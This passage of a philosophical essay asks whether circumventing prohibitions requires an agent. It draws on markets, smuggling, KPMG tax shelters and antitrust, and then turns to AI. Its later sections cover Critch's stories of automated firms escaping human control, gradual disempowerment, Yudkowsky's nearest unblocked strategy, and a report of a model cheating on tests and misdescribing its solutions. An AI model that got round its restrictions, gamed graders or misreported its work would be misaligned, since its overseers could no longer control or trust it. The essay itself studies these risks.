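Tieffenbach's account implies that if a thousand smugglers each devoted their lives to preserving the trade, and it survived exactly as they hoped, an invisible hand would still explain its survival. That sounds perverse, but she can defend it on the ground that no one designed the trade as a whole.

A harder case for her is a trade in which one trafficker controls nine-tenths of the business and moves his shipments around to keep it alive, while hundreds of small smugglers carry the rest. His intention is his alone, so her final definition, taken literally, makes even this trade the work of an invisible hand. She cannot want that result, because she says at the outset that invisible-hand explanations do without a designing intelligence.

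In a footnote, Curren proposes a test that deals with both cases. He suggests that an explanation is of the invisible-hand kind if no individual or group combines the power to bring the outcome about, the effort to do so, and foresight of it. The thousand devoted smugglers each have the foresight and make the effort, but none has the power. The dominant trafficker has all three. The test also gives a sensible answer when a pact exists but does little. If twelve smugglers swear to save the trade, but ten thousand others who have never heard of them do nearly all the smuggling, the twelve have a joint intention but did not design the outcome.

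Even with this repair, the wider definition admits explanations such as "The trade survived because people wanted it to survive," which is less informative than Alchian's story of drivers who never changed their routes. Tieffenbach grants that there may be reasons to keep the old requirement, one of which is that it stops an explanation from mentioning the outcome it is meant to explain. Under the wider definition, an invisible-hand explanation shows that no mind directs the market as a whole, but leaves open whether the participants aim at the overall result. Anyone who cites the invisible hand as proof that nobody wanted the result therefore needs the older, narrower definition.

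### Parallel conduct and agreement

Competition law has to draw a similar line. Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each would gain from a price cut if the other did not respond, but each knows that the other would match it within the hour, so both keep their prices high without having spoken to each other. Lawyers call this *conscious parallelism*, and on its own it is generally lawful.

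In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, so a claim that rivals have colluded requires some kind of agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers complained that the regional telephone companies had all stayed out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court rejected the complaint because each company had its own reasons to stay in its territory. The European Union's rules reach somewhat further and also cover "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly replace competition with cooperation without reaching an agreement. But the Court of Justice held in *Wood Pulp* (1993) that parallel prices prove such a practice only if there is no other plausible explanation.

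American lawyers have long argued over whether this line is in the right place. Donald Turner wrote in 1962 that a court could hardly order a seller to ignore how its rivals will respond, since no sensible business could obey. Richard Posner replied a few years later that a seller who raises its price is in effect making an offer, which its rivals accept by raising theirs. Posner has a point, since customers pay the same high price either way. But Turner was right that it is difficult to forbid people to take account of one another. That difficulty leaves a gap in the law, which may also allow pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high.

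Rivals can make an agreement without meeting. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, asking them to stop cheaper cinemas from showing their films for less than 25 cents or in double bills. Each letter listed all eight as recipients. The distributors largely went along, although nobody proved that they had discussed it with one another. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy, and said it was enough that each distributor knew the others had been invited and then took part. The letter distinguishes this case from the imaginary harbour, where the smugglers coordinated in a similar way without an invitation.

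There is much less doubt that full cartels have a plan. In the 1990s the makers of lysine, an additive for animal feed, met to fix prices and divide up sales. They also agreed that a company that sold more than its share would make up for it by buying from those that had sold less. They would have had no use for this arrangement if their separate decisions had merely happened to fit together.

### Promoters, clients and conspiracies

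KPMG agreed with each of the 186 buyers of its tax shelter BLIPS to carry out a transaction together, but these separate agreements did not give the buyers a joint intention. American courts compare this arrangement to a wheel with a hub and spokes but no rim. In *Kotteakos v. United States* (1946), prosecutors charged a loan broker and many of his customers with a single conspiracy to obtain loans by fraud. The Supreme Court overturned the convictions of customers who appealed, because most of the customers had no connection with one another, and dealing with the same broker did not make them partners in one scheme.

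The organizers of a scheme can see more of it than the participants can. Nozick describes institutions whose designers arrange incentives to produce a pattern, which the designers can see but the people inside cannot. KPMG had planned the whole run of BLIPS sales, while a client saw one tax return. An explanation of how the money escaped tax should include both the client's decision and the firm's plan.

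Two philosophers disagreed about how far such plans can explain social events. Karl Popper attacked what he called the "conspiracy theory of society", the view that we explain a social event by finding the people who wanted it and plotted to bring it about. He accepted that people conspire, but he thought few conspiracies succeed, because events seldom turn out as anyone intends. He thought social science should explain the consequences nobody intended.

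Charles Pigden replied in *Popper Revisited, or What Is Wrong with Conspiracy Theories?* (1995) that Popper had refuted a theory nobody holds, namely that *every* social event is the work of successful plotters. Rejecting that theory gives no reason to doubt that particular conspiracies happen, or that some succeed. Pigden also pointed out that a conspiracy may achieve a good deal before it fails. KPMG, for example, had already made all its tax shelter sales by the time the shelters failed.

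One of Pigden's examples shows how hard it can be to tell a plan from an accident. When George II became king in 1727, he delayed naming a chief minister, and rival politicians competed for his favour by voting him a larger income than any earlier king had received. A courtier, Lord Hervey, could not decide whether the delay was a clever scheme or mere indecision, since either would have had the same effect. Pigden cites another politician's papers, which show that Robert Walpole, who was supposedly in disgrace, was already discussing the royal income with George the day after news of the old king's death arrived. Even when an outcome fits both explanations, dated records such as these papers and KPMG's emails can settle whether it was planned.

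Galbraith (2022), in *Pigden Revisited, or In Defence of Popper’s Critique of the Conspiracy Theory*, argues that Pigden misread Popper, and that Popper was criticising social science that stops once it has discovered what people intended, not belief in particular conspiracies. If so, Pigden's and Popper's views are compatible, and both are right about circumvention. Pigden's point applies to individual schemes, which people often do plan in secret, while Popper's applies to the market, where the effect of a plan depends on what everyone else is doing.

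*Popperian Situational Analysis* illustrates Popper's point with a man who wants to buy a television. His purchase may push the price up by adding to demand, or help bring it down by making mass production worthwhile, but his motive is the same in both cases. A smuggler's intention to evade is an equally poor guide to his effect on the trade. He may open a quiet route for many others if he is the first to try it, or help attract the patrol that closes it if he is the thousandth.

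### Firms as agents

In this account, KPMG planned, judged and decided, but that may be only a convenient way of referring to its partners. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* observes that groups do not seem to have minds or brains, so it is puzzling how they could intend anything.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit answered the puzzle in their book *Group Agency* (2011) by asking what any agent must be able to do. An agent must have states that represent how things are, have states that specify how things should be, and be able to act on both to change things when they do not match. Their simplest example is a small robot that moves around a table and sets fallen cylinders upright. A group that meets these conditions as a group, with reasonable consistency over time, is a *group agent*.

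Consistency is harder for a group than it may seem. Suppose three partners in a firm are considering a new tax shelter and agree that the firm should sell it only if it is both legal and profitable.

| | Is it legal? | Is it profitable? | Should the firm sell it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First partner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second partner | Yes | No | No |
| Third partner | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

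Although each partner's judgements are consistent, the majority votes conflict, because they hold that the shelter is legal and profitable but that the firm should not sell it. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. The firm can escape it by adopting a procedure, such as voting on the first two questions and letting those answers decide the third. It will then sell the shelter, although two of the three partners think it should not. The firm's decision follows from its own recorded judgements but differs from what most of its members would have chosen, which is List and Pettit's main reason for treating such a group as an agent in its own right.

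Real firms have many procedures of this kind, such as keeping accounts, setting targets, recording decisions and giving certain people authority to settle disputes. Once KPMG had approved BLIPS, the firm's position was that the shelter could go on sale, even though one of its reviewers remained unconvinced. List and Pettit would accept that every step was the act of some partner or employee, since they do not think a group agent has any mysterious force beyond its members. But they claim that nobody can work out what the firm will do just by adding up what its members want.

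### Markets and the conditions for agency

A market ordinarily has no such procedures. One smuggler uses route B because he thinks it is safe, while another avoids it because he thinks it is dangerous. If they were officers of one firm, somebody would have to settle the disagreement before the firm could send a boat. In a market, each man can act on his own belief and bear the consequences if he is wrong. Nobody records a view of route B on behalf of the whole market or has the authority to revise it.

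The best argument that separate intentions do add up to a plan begins with prices. Hayek argued that a price condenses scattered information about scarcity that no single trader has, so a price might be called a representation of how things are. Prices also have a kind of consistency. If cocaine costs more in one city than in the next by more than the cost of moving it, traders will buy in the cheaper city and sell in the more expensive one until the gap closes. A market can also seem to correct departures from a goal, much as the robot puts its cylinders back upright. When the police seize a large shipment, the price rises, the higher price draws in more smugglers, and the supply recovers.

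Much of this is true, and it shows that a market can process information that none of its members has. The weak part of the comparison is the goal. The robot has its own goal and keeps lifting cylinders whether or not anybody wants them upright. If buyers lost their taste for cocaine, the price would fall, smugglers would leave the trade, and the market would do nothing to restore the old volume. After a seizure, supply simply returned to the level that buyers would pay for and smugglers would provide. A firm can keep to a decision that most of its members oppose, as the three partners' firm did, but an ordinary market has no such decision, and its supposed goal changes when its participants want something else.

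Participants can give a market some of what it lacks, as the lysine makers did when they set targets for the whole trade, checked them against actual sales, and had a way to correct the difference. A cartel with settled procedures for doing this might well meet List and Pettit's conditions. The agent would then be the cartel, which would not include the farmers who bought its lysine, though they were just as much part of the market.

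## Whether the participants' intentions change the outcome

The outcome in a market with no aims of its own may still depend on the aims of the people in it. A market is "mindless" in the most demanding sense if the participants' aims make no difference to the outcome. Emails and interviews can't settle whether that is true, because they show what people wanted, not what would have happened with other people in their places.

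Whether the participants' intentions change the outcome depends on who replaces them. In a *like-for-like swap*, the newcomers want the same things as the people they replace. In a *scrupulous swap*, the newcomers are unwilling to evade the rule. If a smuggler retires and sells his boat to a cousin who also wants money and doesn't mind breaking the law, the smuggling continues. If he sells it to a cousin who takes tourists fishing, the boat is no longer used for smuggling, and the trade recovers only if someone else takes it up.

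A market can survive any number of changes in its participants if the newcomers have the same intentions, and still collapse if the newcomers are more scrupulous. KPMG was replaceable as a seller of the FLIP tax shelter, because PricewaterhouseCoopers and Wachovia Bank sold it too. But all three firms wanted the fees, so their example doesn't show what would happen in a market whose advisers would have refused such fees.

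### Tight constraints

In 1994 the philosopher Debra Satz and the political scientist John Ferejohn argued that people's circumstances sometimes explain their behaviour better than their psychology does. They were discussing rational choice theory, which explains behaviour by supposing that people choose the best means to their ends. Most philosophers take the theory to describe what happens in people's heads. Protevi (2016), in *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn*, explains that Satz and Ferejohn consider this reading optional. In their reading, the theory describes the situation people are in and requires only that people behave as if they were maximising something.

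Satz and Ferejohn use the theory of the firm as one of their main examples. Economists predict that firms in a competitive market will maximise profit, and many combinations of belief and desire could lead an owner to do so. One owner might love money while another dreads dismissing her staff, but the prediction stays the same if either sells to the other. Satz and Ferejohn also cite James Scott's work on peasants who live close to starvation. They avoid risk because one bad harvest could kill them, so an observer can work out their interests from their position without surveying their temperaments.

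Satz and Ferejohn accept that people have beliefs and desires, but they hold that a harsh environment selects for the psychologies that fit it. They think rational choice theory is most credible "under conditions of scarcity, where human choice is severely constrained". An importer with thin profits whose rivals all avoid a heavy duty is constrained in this way. A Ludlow householder subject to the window tax had more choice, since nobody lost a house by keeping a tenth window, and some people kept one. KPMG also had more choice, since it survived a penalty much larger than its earnings from tax shelters and so could have done without them.

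The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied in 1995 that explanations of this kind still rest on claims about what people believe and want. A new duty changes what an importer does only if someone at the firm notices it and minds paying. Satz and Ferejohn can answer that firms where nobody notices will fail, and that the survivors may have many different motives. But they also accept that an explanation based on circumstances must fit at least one account of what individuals do. For smuggling, every such account includes somebody who will carry the goods, for whatever reason, so the explanation doesn't cover a case where everyone refuses. Their argument therefore works when one motive for the same act replaces another, but Hausman's reply is a reason not to extend it further.

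### Robust agent-agnostic processes

The AI researcher Andrew Critch has made a similar argument about technology. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes *agent-agnostic processes*, whose outcomes depend little on which particular agents fill the roles. Critch's everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and he catches up. The people at the front choose the way, but it hardly matters who they are, and they may change places during the walk.

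The walkers are interchangeable, but they have all agreed to go to the restaurant. Critch remarks that it can be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to talk one member out of it. The group would therefore still go if one walker were replaced by another who had also agreed to go, but not if the group changed its mind.

Critch's main illustration is a series of stories about an imaginary future economy. In one, software takes over the work of managers, and companies that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, people lose control of them, and eventually the companies use up the land, water and air that people need. In a second version, software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, banks automate themselves to keep up with the companies, whereas in the first story the companies abandoned banks for digital currencies. All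 three stories end the same way because competition to produce pushes in the same direction in each. Critch calls this competition a control loop, though he warns against treating it as an agent. He thinks that explanations in terms of agents and in terms of competition are compatible but suggest different remedies: changing what the agents want, or making them compete less.

In the comments on the post, other AI researchers objected mainly that the stories depend on systems with the wrong aims. They asked why software that really served a company's shareholders would keep using up the air those shareholders breathe, or fail to warn them. Critch answered that a board might tell its automated chief executive to stop consulting it, because consultation slows the company down and the board fears falling behind. Boards might do this even though none of them wants the result and each wishes the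 others would still be consulted.

That answer works only if caution puts people at a large disadvantage. One critic thought the disadvantage would be small. If an owner saves 95 per cent of his income in an economy where the average is 99 per cent, he will still have more than half of his original share of the economy after it has grown ten-thousandfold. Others pointed out that large companies can stay inefficient for years, and that governments have restrained companies over much smaller dangers.

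The disagreement is about whether the outcome would change if scrupulous participants replaced the current ones. From one story to the next, Critch mostly replaces participants with similar ones. He varies who automates first, but almost everyone goes along with automation. The exceptions are countries with strict rules, which relax them or lose influence. Critch stipulates that outcome, and the critics ask how likely it is.

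Jan Kulveit and colleagues make a related argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), but in theirs it matters a great deal who fills the roles. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems take over this work, that reason weakens, even if no system ever seeks power. Replacing people with machines also removes participants who might have refused. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that no longer needs human soldiers no longer has to worry about that.

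### Predicting where drug routes will move

Turnover among participants in the Mexican drug trade has been frequent and violent. Between 2007 and the early 2010s, the violence killed more than 60,000 people, most of them traffickers killed by other traffickers, while the road network stayed the same. *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War* (Dell, 2015) tested whether a map of those roads could be used to predict where the trade would go when the authorities cracked down.

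Police usually choose where to act, so Dell first needed crackdowns whose locations were decided more or less by chance. Mexico's governing party, the PAN, was leading the campaign against traffickers, and its mayors helped. She therefore compared municipalities where the PAN had narrowly won the mayor's office with others where it had narrowly lost. The two groups had been alike beforehand. Afterwards, drug-related killings rose to 5.5 times their earlier rate where the PAN had won and only doubled where it had lost. Her evidence suggests that crackdowns weakened the traffickers in charge and that rivals then fought to replace them.

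To predict the new routes, she started from the places that produce heroin, marijuana or methamphetamine and ended at ports and crossings into the United States. In the simplest version of her model, each trafficker takes the route with the lowest cost, where

cost = total length of the roads, or infinity if the route enters a municipality that the PAN has narrowly won.

Suppose the shortest route to the border runs 300 kilometres through one town, and two others run 340 and 500 kilometres through different towns. When a PAN mayor takes office in the first town, the traffic in the model moves to the 340-kilometre route, which is almost literally the nearest unblocked strategy.

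Dell drew the routes without using data on drug seizures, so she could use seizures to check them. She looked at 1,869 municipalities that neither produced drugs nor had a close election of their own. When one of the model's routes passed through a municipality, the chance that the authorities would seize Mexican-made drugs there in a given month rose from 5.4 to 7 per cent, and the value of the seizures rose by about 18 per cent. The chance of a drug-related killing rose from 4.8 to 6.2 per cent.

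The results were similar when Dell left out municipalities next to the ones the PAN had won, which makes it less likely that police had simply become more active across the whole region around a crackdown. Seizures of cocaine, which enters Mexico from abroad and generally travels by other roads, did not increase, though they should have if the police had been searching harder. The prediction was less reliable over a longer period. When she added elections up to 2010, the link between predicted routes and the value of seizures was no longer statistically significant.

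Dell's model includes nothing about any trafficker's character, and its success is good evidence that traffickers are replaceable. But it does assume that they want to get drugs to the border as cheaply as possible. Dell also assumes that one trafficker plans the whole journey, in contrast to a chain of dealers who each sell to the next town. The cartels in the NarcoLogic simulation likewise plan their own routes. Dell could not have learned from a map what would happen if the people who took over a route were unwilling to carry drugs.

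She also could not tell from it how much of the trade moved and how much stopped. She declined to estimate this because she would have had to guess how much farmers grew and what share the police caught.

### Diplomats who could park anywhere

New York City accidentally came close to testing what happens when more scrupulous people replace less scrupulous ones. Until late 2002, diplomats at the United Nations had to follow the city's parking rules, but diplomatic immunity protected them from any penalty for ignoring fines. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, they ran up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets, worth over $18 million. The most common offence was stopping in a loading zone, typically in front of someone else's driveway or business.

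Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, compared diplomats from 149 countries. The diplomats had similar jobs and the same immunity, and 87 per cent of the missions were within a mile of the UN buildings, so parking was about equally hard for everyone. If only circumstances mattered, they should all have parked illegally at high rates. The table shows the average yearly number of unpaid parking violations per diplomat for some of these countries, before and after New York began to enforce the rules in November 2002.

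| Country | Before enforcement | After enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Bulgaria | 119.0 | 1.64 |
| Nigeria | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Brazil | 30.3 | 0.23 |
| Italy | 14.8 | 0.80 |

During the years without enforcement, Kuwait's diplomats averaged about one unpaid parking ticket each per working day, while those from Canada, Japan and the Scandinavian countries had none. All of them were subject to the same rule and had the same immunity, so the difference between hundreds of violations a year and zero came from the diplomats themselves.

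Fisman and Miguel attribute the differences to norms about corruption that diplomats bring from home. Countries that surveys rate as more corrupt did have more violations, even after controlling for region, national income and officials' pay. However, the raw correlation is weak, at about 0.18, and the worst offender, Kuwait, was rated low on corruption. Some clean records also have other explanations. Each mission had two legal parking spaces, which may have been enough for the smallest, and diplomats from a few countries parked illegally but paid the fines. The evidence that diplomats behaved differently under the same immunity is therefore much stronger than the evidence about why they did.

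In October 2002 the city gained the power to remove the diplomatic plates of cars with several unpaid tickets, and it used this power against 30 countries as a warning to the others. Violations fell by about 98 per cent. Differences between countries, which had run into the hundreds of tickets, shrank to one or two a year. Satz and Ferejohn would expect this, since a strong enough constraint makes people with different characters behave alike. But here the constraint produced compliance, and it worked because diplomats wanted to keep their plates.

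During the years without penalties, diplomats also committed more violations the longer they stayed in New York, and the increase was especially large for those from countries with little corruption. A group of scrupulous newcomers may therefore become less scrupulous even if its members stay the same.

### When scruples cost a firm its business

A defender of the selection-based account can reply that parking is not a market. A Norwegian diplomat who paid for a garage did not lose her post to a Kuwaiti diplomat who parked in loading zones, so the scruples of diplomats like her could continue to affect the total number of violations.

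In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004), the economist Andrei Shleifer argued that competition can lead people to break rules they would rather follow. If one importer bribes customs officers to reduce its duty, its costs fall and it can undercut the rest. The others must then bribe too or lose customers. Shleifer made the same argument about employers who use child labour. He argued that an owner who hates bribery may still pay bribes to avoid closing, although people tend to blame such conduct on greed. Replacing the owners in a competitive market with more scrupulous people could therefore fail to stop the bribery, because the new owners would give in or go out of business.

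How long evaders take to dominate a trade depends on how much of an advantage evasion gives them. Suppose that one of 100 importers of equal size evades a duty and the rest refuse to. If the evader's business grows 25 per cent a year relative to each of the others, it will have more than half the trade after 21 years. If it grows only 2 per cent a year relative to each of them, that will take over 230 years, and the government will probably have changed the duty by then. If none of the 100 importers evades the duty, the evaders' share stays at zero.

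The calculation leaves out newcomers and imitators, who could make the change much faster. It also leaves out the costs of evading the rules, such as fines and the loss of customers who prefer an honest supplier. Shleifer was hopeful about the long run because he thought that competition makes societies richer and that richer people are more willing to pay for ethical conduct.

KPMG's records partly fit Shleifer's argument. The firm believed that its competitors were not registering their tax shelters, so registering its own would have put it at a disadvantage. But a disadvantage in selling one product is much less serious than bankruptcy. A firm that says "our competitors do it" may be describing a real threat to its survival or excusing a profitable choice. To tell which, an investigator has to find out what happened to firms that refused. Shleifer's argument is strongest where the evaded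 cost is large, customers care mostly about price and penalties are rare.

### Selection held in reserve

Philip Pettit has shown how people's intentions and selection can both have a place in explaining circumvention. In *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes* (2000), he asks the reader to imagine a ball rolling in a straight line between two rows of posts. The ball never touches the posts, so they don't cause it to roll straight. But if a gust of wind pushed it sideways, they would return it to its path. The posts explain why the ball's course is *resilient*, meaning that the ball would keep to it despite disturbances.

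Self-interest can constrain what people do even when it isn't their usual motive. Pettit supposes that people mostly act out of habit, friendship or principle and give little thought to their own advantage. But when a course of action threatens to seriously harm their interests, "alarm bells" ring and self-interest takes over. He says that although American slave-holders often defended slavery in religious terms, their economic interests can still explain why it withstood its critics for so long.

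In *virtual selection*, a selective process has likewise done nothing so far but would act if the pattern were in danger. Pettit's example is the golf club. Golf clubs may have spread only because people enjoy hitting a ball. But they also help well-off members make business contacts, so if fees rose sharply, many members would notice what they stood to lose and stay.

Deliberate planning can be the actual cause of circumvention even when the result does not depend on the planners. Suppose every importer of a certain steel plans a route around a duty. The steel avoids the duty because of their plans, not because competition has driven out importers who pay it. But if most of them abandoned their plans, the few who carried on would undercut them and take over the trade. The importers' intentions therefore produce the evasion, but it would continue even if most of them changed their minds.

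A practice's usefulness can explain why it persists only if something would restore the practice if it stopped. Pettit accepts that usefulness alone doesn't show that this would happen. Sociologists once claimed that unequal rewards persist because they get important but unattractive jobs filled. Pettit replies that even if society would suffer without unequal rewards, no individual could restore them alone, so the explanation fails unless some body such as the government would step in. Likewise, a claim that evasion would continue without its present organisers needs evidence that customers would still pay and that other people would be able and willing to supply them.

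The force held in reserve may also consist of intentions. Golf club members stay because they think about what they would lose, and Pettit grants that many explanations of this kind turn out to involve rational choice. If other people are eager to take the place of today's smugglers, the trade will survive when the smugglers are replaced by people with similar intentions, and even when all of them come to reject smuggling. It won't survive if people with scruples about smuggling replace both the current smugglers and those waiting to join.

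In one of Pettit's examples, intentions come closer to being irrelevant. New politicians believe, on good evidence, that harsh prison sentences do no good, so they reduce them. Sooner or later someone commits a shocking crime, the newspapers report it, the public is outraged, and politicians who want to be re-elected promise tougher sentences. Harsh sentencing returns even though the people in charge set out to end it, because the voters and editors are the same as before. A drug market is similar if the police or the clergy persuade every present smuggler to stop but buyers are still willing to pay as much as before. The price rises, and the offer reaches people whom nobody has persuaded. Whether a market survives when scrupulous people replace some of its participants thus depends heavily on which roles they fill.

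### Some evasion or this scheme

Pettit distinguishes the resilience of a pattern from its emergence, which is how it came about. The competitors ready to take KPMG's place might explain why wealthy Americans would have found some way to claim false losses in 1999 whatever KPMG did, but they cannot explain why so many used BLIPS in particular. That explanation has to mention the people who designed the shelter and the partners who approved it.

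Selection can sometimes also explain a particular scheme, as in the STEALTH simulator, though there the programmers had supplied the parts. In real markets, a few people usually invent a scheme and many copy it, so replacing an inventor may change which scheme gets copied, but replacing a copier changes little. Which scheme is used also matters to people outside the trade. The traffickers in Dell's study would have found some road to the border in any case, but the road they took affected which towns had more killings.

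Whether *any* evasion occurs can also depend on particular people, if few are able to do it. Suppose that one person in a hundred is willing to evade a certain rule and that n people have the means. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one will do it is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If each person able to get around a rule independently has a 1 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one will is over 99 per cent with 500 such people and about 3 per cent with three. Any householder in Ludlow could board up a window to avoid the window tax, so even if most were honest, a few would probably have cheated. Very few companies could have designed a chip like Nvidia's H20. If Nvidia and its handful of rivals had all declined to make one, Chinese buyers could not have bought such a chip from them, but could still have turned to smugglers, since relabelling a box takes much less skill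 than designing a chip.

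## What the market case shows about whether such behaviour needs an agent

The argument from markets has two premises, that markets get round prohibitions and that markets have no mind. Its conclusion is that getting round prohibitions does not require a mind.

A single example of a mindless market getting round a rule would prove that doing so does not take a mind, just as a single penguin proves that a bird need not be able to fly. But the argument fails if "mind" means one thing in the premise and another in the conclusion, as it usually does here.

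The second premise is believable because a market has no central planner. The conclusion is surprising only if it means that circumvention can happen without anyone having aims. The market case doesn't show that, because the householders of Ludlow and the partners of KPMG had aims, even though the markets they belonged to had none.

The argument becomes valid if "no mind" has the same meaning throughout. If it means "no aims anywhere", the second premise is false of every market with people in it. If it means "no central planner", the premise is true, but the conclusion leaves open whether an AI system without aims could get round its restrictions.

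### Three possible conclusions

The market case might support any of three conclusions, each bolder than the one before:

- Circumvention needs no central agent.
- Circumvention needs nobody who aims at the overall result.
- Circumvention needs no aims at all.

Markets are good evidence that circumvention needs no central agent. Nobody directed the householders who stopped at nine windows. A central planner can still extend what a market achieves, as the cartels did in the NarcoLogic simulation, but not every kind of evasion needs one.

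A market can also produce an overall result that nobody intended. The frightened householders whose stolen handguns ended up with murderers wanted only to be safe. The lysine makers did intend an outcome for their whole trade, but their cartel does not prove that every evasion requires a plan.

The market case cannot show that circumvention can happen without any aims, because everyone in these markets wanted something, even if only a cheap house or a quiet life. Without those wants, there would have been no trade to tax or forbid. Even in the imagined town whose builders had never read the tax schedule, tenants compared costs.

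Other evidence does support the bold conclusion that such behaviour needs no agent. STEALTH's tax schemes and the Q-learning sellers got round rules without any intent, though a critic can object that programmers wrote the goal of saving tax or making profit into the software. That objection does not apply to herbicide resistance, which spreads among weeds that have no aims, in the fields of farmers who are trying to kill them.

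Some circumvention therefore needs no aims, though the cases of smugglers and bankers don't show this. It is harder to say how much circumvention is possible without aims. *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (Nayebi, 2026) describes a result that bears on this question. A system that always takes the same action can succeed on a simple task without predicting anything. But Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 that an agent must contain a *world model*, a good estimate of how its actions change its surroundings, if it performs well enough on every goal in a sufficiently rich family of multi-step tasks. The proof covers agents that can fully observe their surroundings and whose choices involve no chance.

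An agent that could get around almost any rule, in many steps, would probably need a world model, though a smuggler who has always used an unwatched road does not. A world model is different from an aim, but a planner needs both. The cases without aims are therefore most convincing for nearby substitutes that are immediately profitable, and least convincing for schemes like Kornman's, whose early steps made no money.

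Critch's stories about an automated economy require only that circumvention can happen without a central agent, because the companies in them pursue aims of their own. The bolder claim, that it can happen without any agent at all, matters for arguments that a single AI system could get around its restrictions without wanting anything. Those arguments have to rely on evidence from weeds and simulations instead of markets.

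### Yudkowsky's preconditions

Yudkowsky's argument about the nearest unblocked strategy does not depend on markets either. He expects the pattern to recur under three conditions about the system, the range of options and how well the designers know what they want.

Yudkowsky's theory requires the system to be a *consequentialist*, meaning that it chooses actions for their consequences, or to conduct some other search. That search only has to come upon a similar option that meets the same criterion when one option is blocked. A trafficker who works out which harbour to use next is a consequentialist, whereas STEALTH's population of tax schemes conducts only the other kind of search. The theory therefore already allows for circumvention without an agent.

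There must also be too many options for the designers to be sure they have covered everything near the forbidden one. In noughts and crosses, a designer who forbids a program to play in the centre can check that none of the other eight squares works almost like the centre, but nobody could check every drug that might replace heroin. In STEALTH, evasion failed from the start when the audit sheets covered every profitable trick, as this condition predicts. The designers of the window tax could list every number of windows a house might have, but not every way of hiding a window from an assessor.

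Finally, the designers must lack a complete specification of what they want. Chess is too complicated for people to list all the winning moves, but they can define checkmate exactly, so they need not keep patching a chess program's definition of a win. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a crude early program that, for some strange reason, keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board. If its programmers forbid that, it may well throw the queen onto the left edge for the same reason. Parliament was in a similar position to those programmers when it taxed windows because it lacked a better measure of prosperity.

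Yudkowsky mentions economic life but warns that people obeying the law are a poor analogy for mathematical algorithms. He observes that people in business sometimes expect no penalty for following the letter of a law while ignoring its spirit. When a government outlaws something profitable, they very often switch to something similar that only just complies. He offers this as evidence that the theory holds in practice for at least some agents, namely humans, who meet his first condition because they choose by consequences. A writer who cites the same behaviour as a case without agents is making a different claim.

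### Learning the point of a patch

If a system keeps finding behaviours close to the ones its designers forbid, they might try to teach it the purpose of the prohibitions. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* illustrates this with a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. Its designers add a patch, a rule against breaking white vases. The robot then breaks a blue one, and they add another patch. After several more vases of different colours, the robot would do better to treat the patches as examples and infer that it should not break vases.

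The proposal is more ambitious when the patches have less in common. Designers might tell a robot not to vacuum the cat, not to use bleach on paintings and not to obey drunk people, and hope it works out for itself that it should not imprison small children. The post leaves open whether any set of examples could teach a robot to generalise that far, and raises the possibility that the robot would learn to manipulate the people who write the patches.

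One commenter on the post sees reason for optimism because neural networks tend to learn the simplest rule that fits their examples, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. The reply is that the simplest rule is sometimes the wrong one. If people reward a system by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may fit the examples and be simpler than any description of what those people wanted.

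Yudkowsky was also doubtful because he thought a set of examples was unlikely to convey all the distinctions people make when they use a word like "poisonous". The word seems simple because people make those distinctions without effort, but an exact chemical description of everything that is not poisonous would be enormously complicated. His objection is weaker for language models, which learn how such words are used from a vast amount of human writing.

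Some evidence now suggests that models can learn more from training than the examples contain. In 2026 OpenAI reported on its alignment blog that it had mixed a small amount of training in traits such as honesty and openness to correction into a model's ordinary training. The model improved across a range of related behaviours and did better than a comparison model on more than 80 per cent of over 50 independent tests.

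*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports less encouraging evidence from tests that gave models an obvious opportunity to cheat. Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of attempts on average, compared with about 30 per cent for the next most honest model, Opus 5.5. But it misdescribed its own solutions and exploited weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5 did. A model would behave like this if it had learned particular prohibitions without the reasons for them. However, the results are tentative, and such tests cannot show which part of the model's training produced the pattern.

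In the tax shelter industry, KPMG understood the purpose of the law and used that knowledge to imitate compliance in its standard letter. A system that has been taught the purpose of a prohibition will likewise keep looking for similar actions that the prohibition doesn't cover, unless it also gives that purpose some weight when it acts.

### How training spreads behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a *grader* scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader is usually another program. This is selection among behaviours, and Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that it obeys an equation from evolutionary biology. Suppose that s measures how much of some trait an output has, and that ω is the output's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Then

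change in the average level of the trait = Cov(ω, s).

The covariance on the right is positive when outputs with more of the trait tend to gain probability. The geneticist George Price's full equation, published in 1970, has a second term for changes in a given output's trait score. That term is zero when the trait depends only on the prompt and the output.

The three smuggling routes obey the same equation. Let s be 1 for a smuggler on route B and 0 for anyone else. In the first round, 54.8 per cent of all smugglers survive and everyone on B does, so ω for B is 1 ÷ 0.548, or 1.825. The covariance is

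0.08 × 1.825 − 0.08 = 0.066,

which is the rise in B's share from 8 to 14.6 per cent. Nothing in the calculation depends on what the smugglers, or the model, had in mind.

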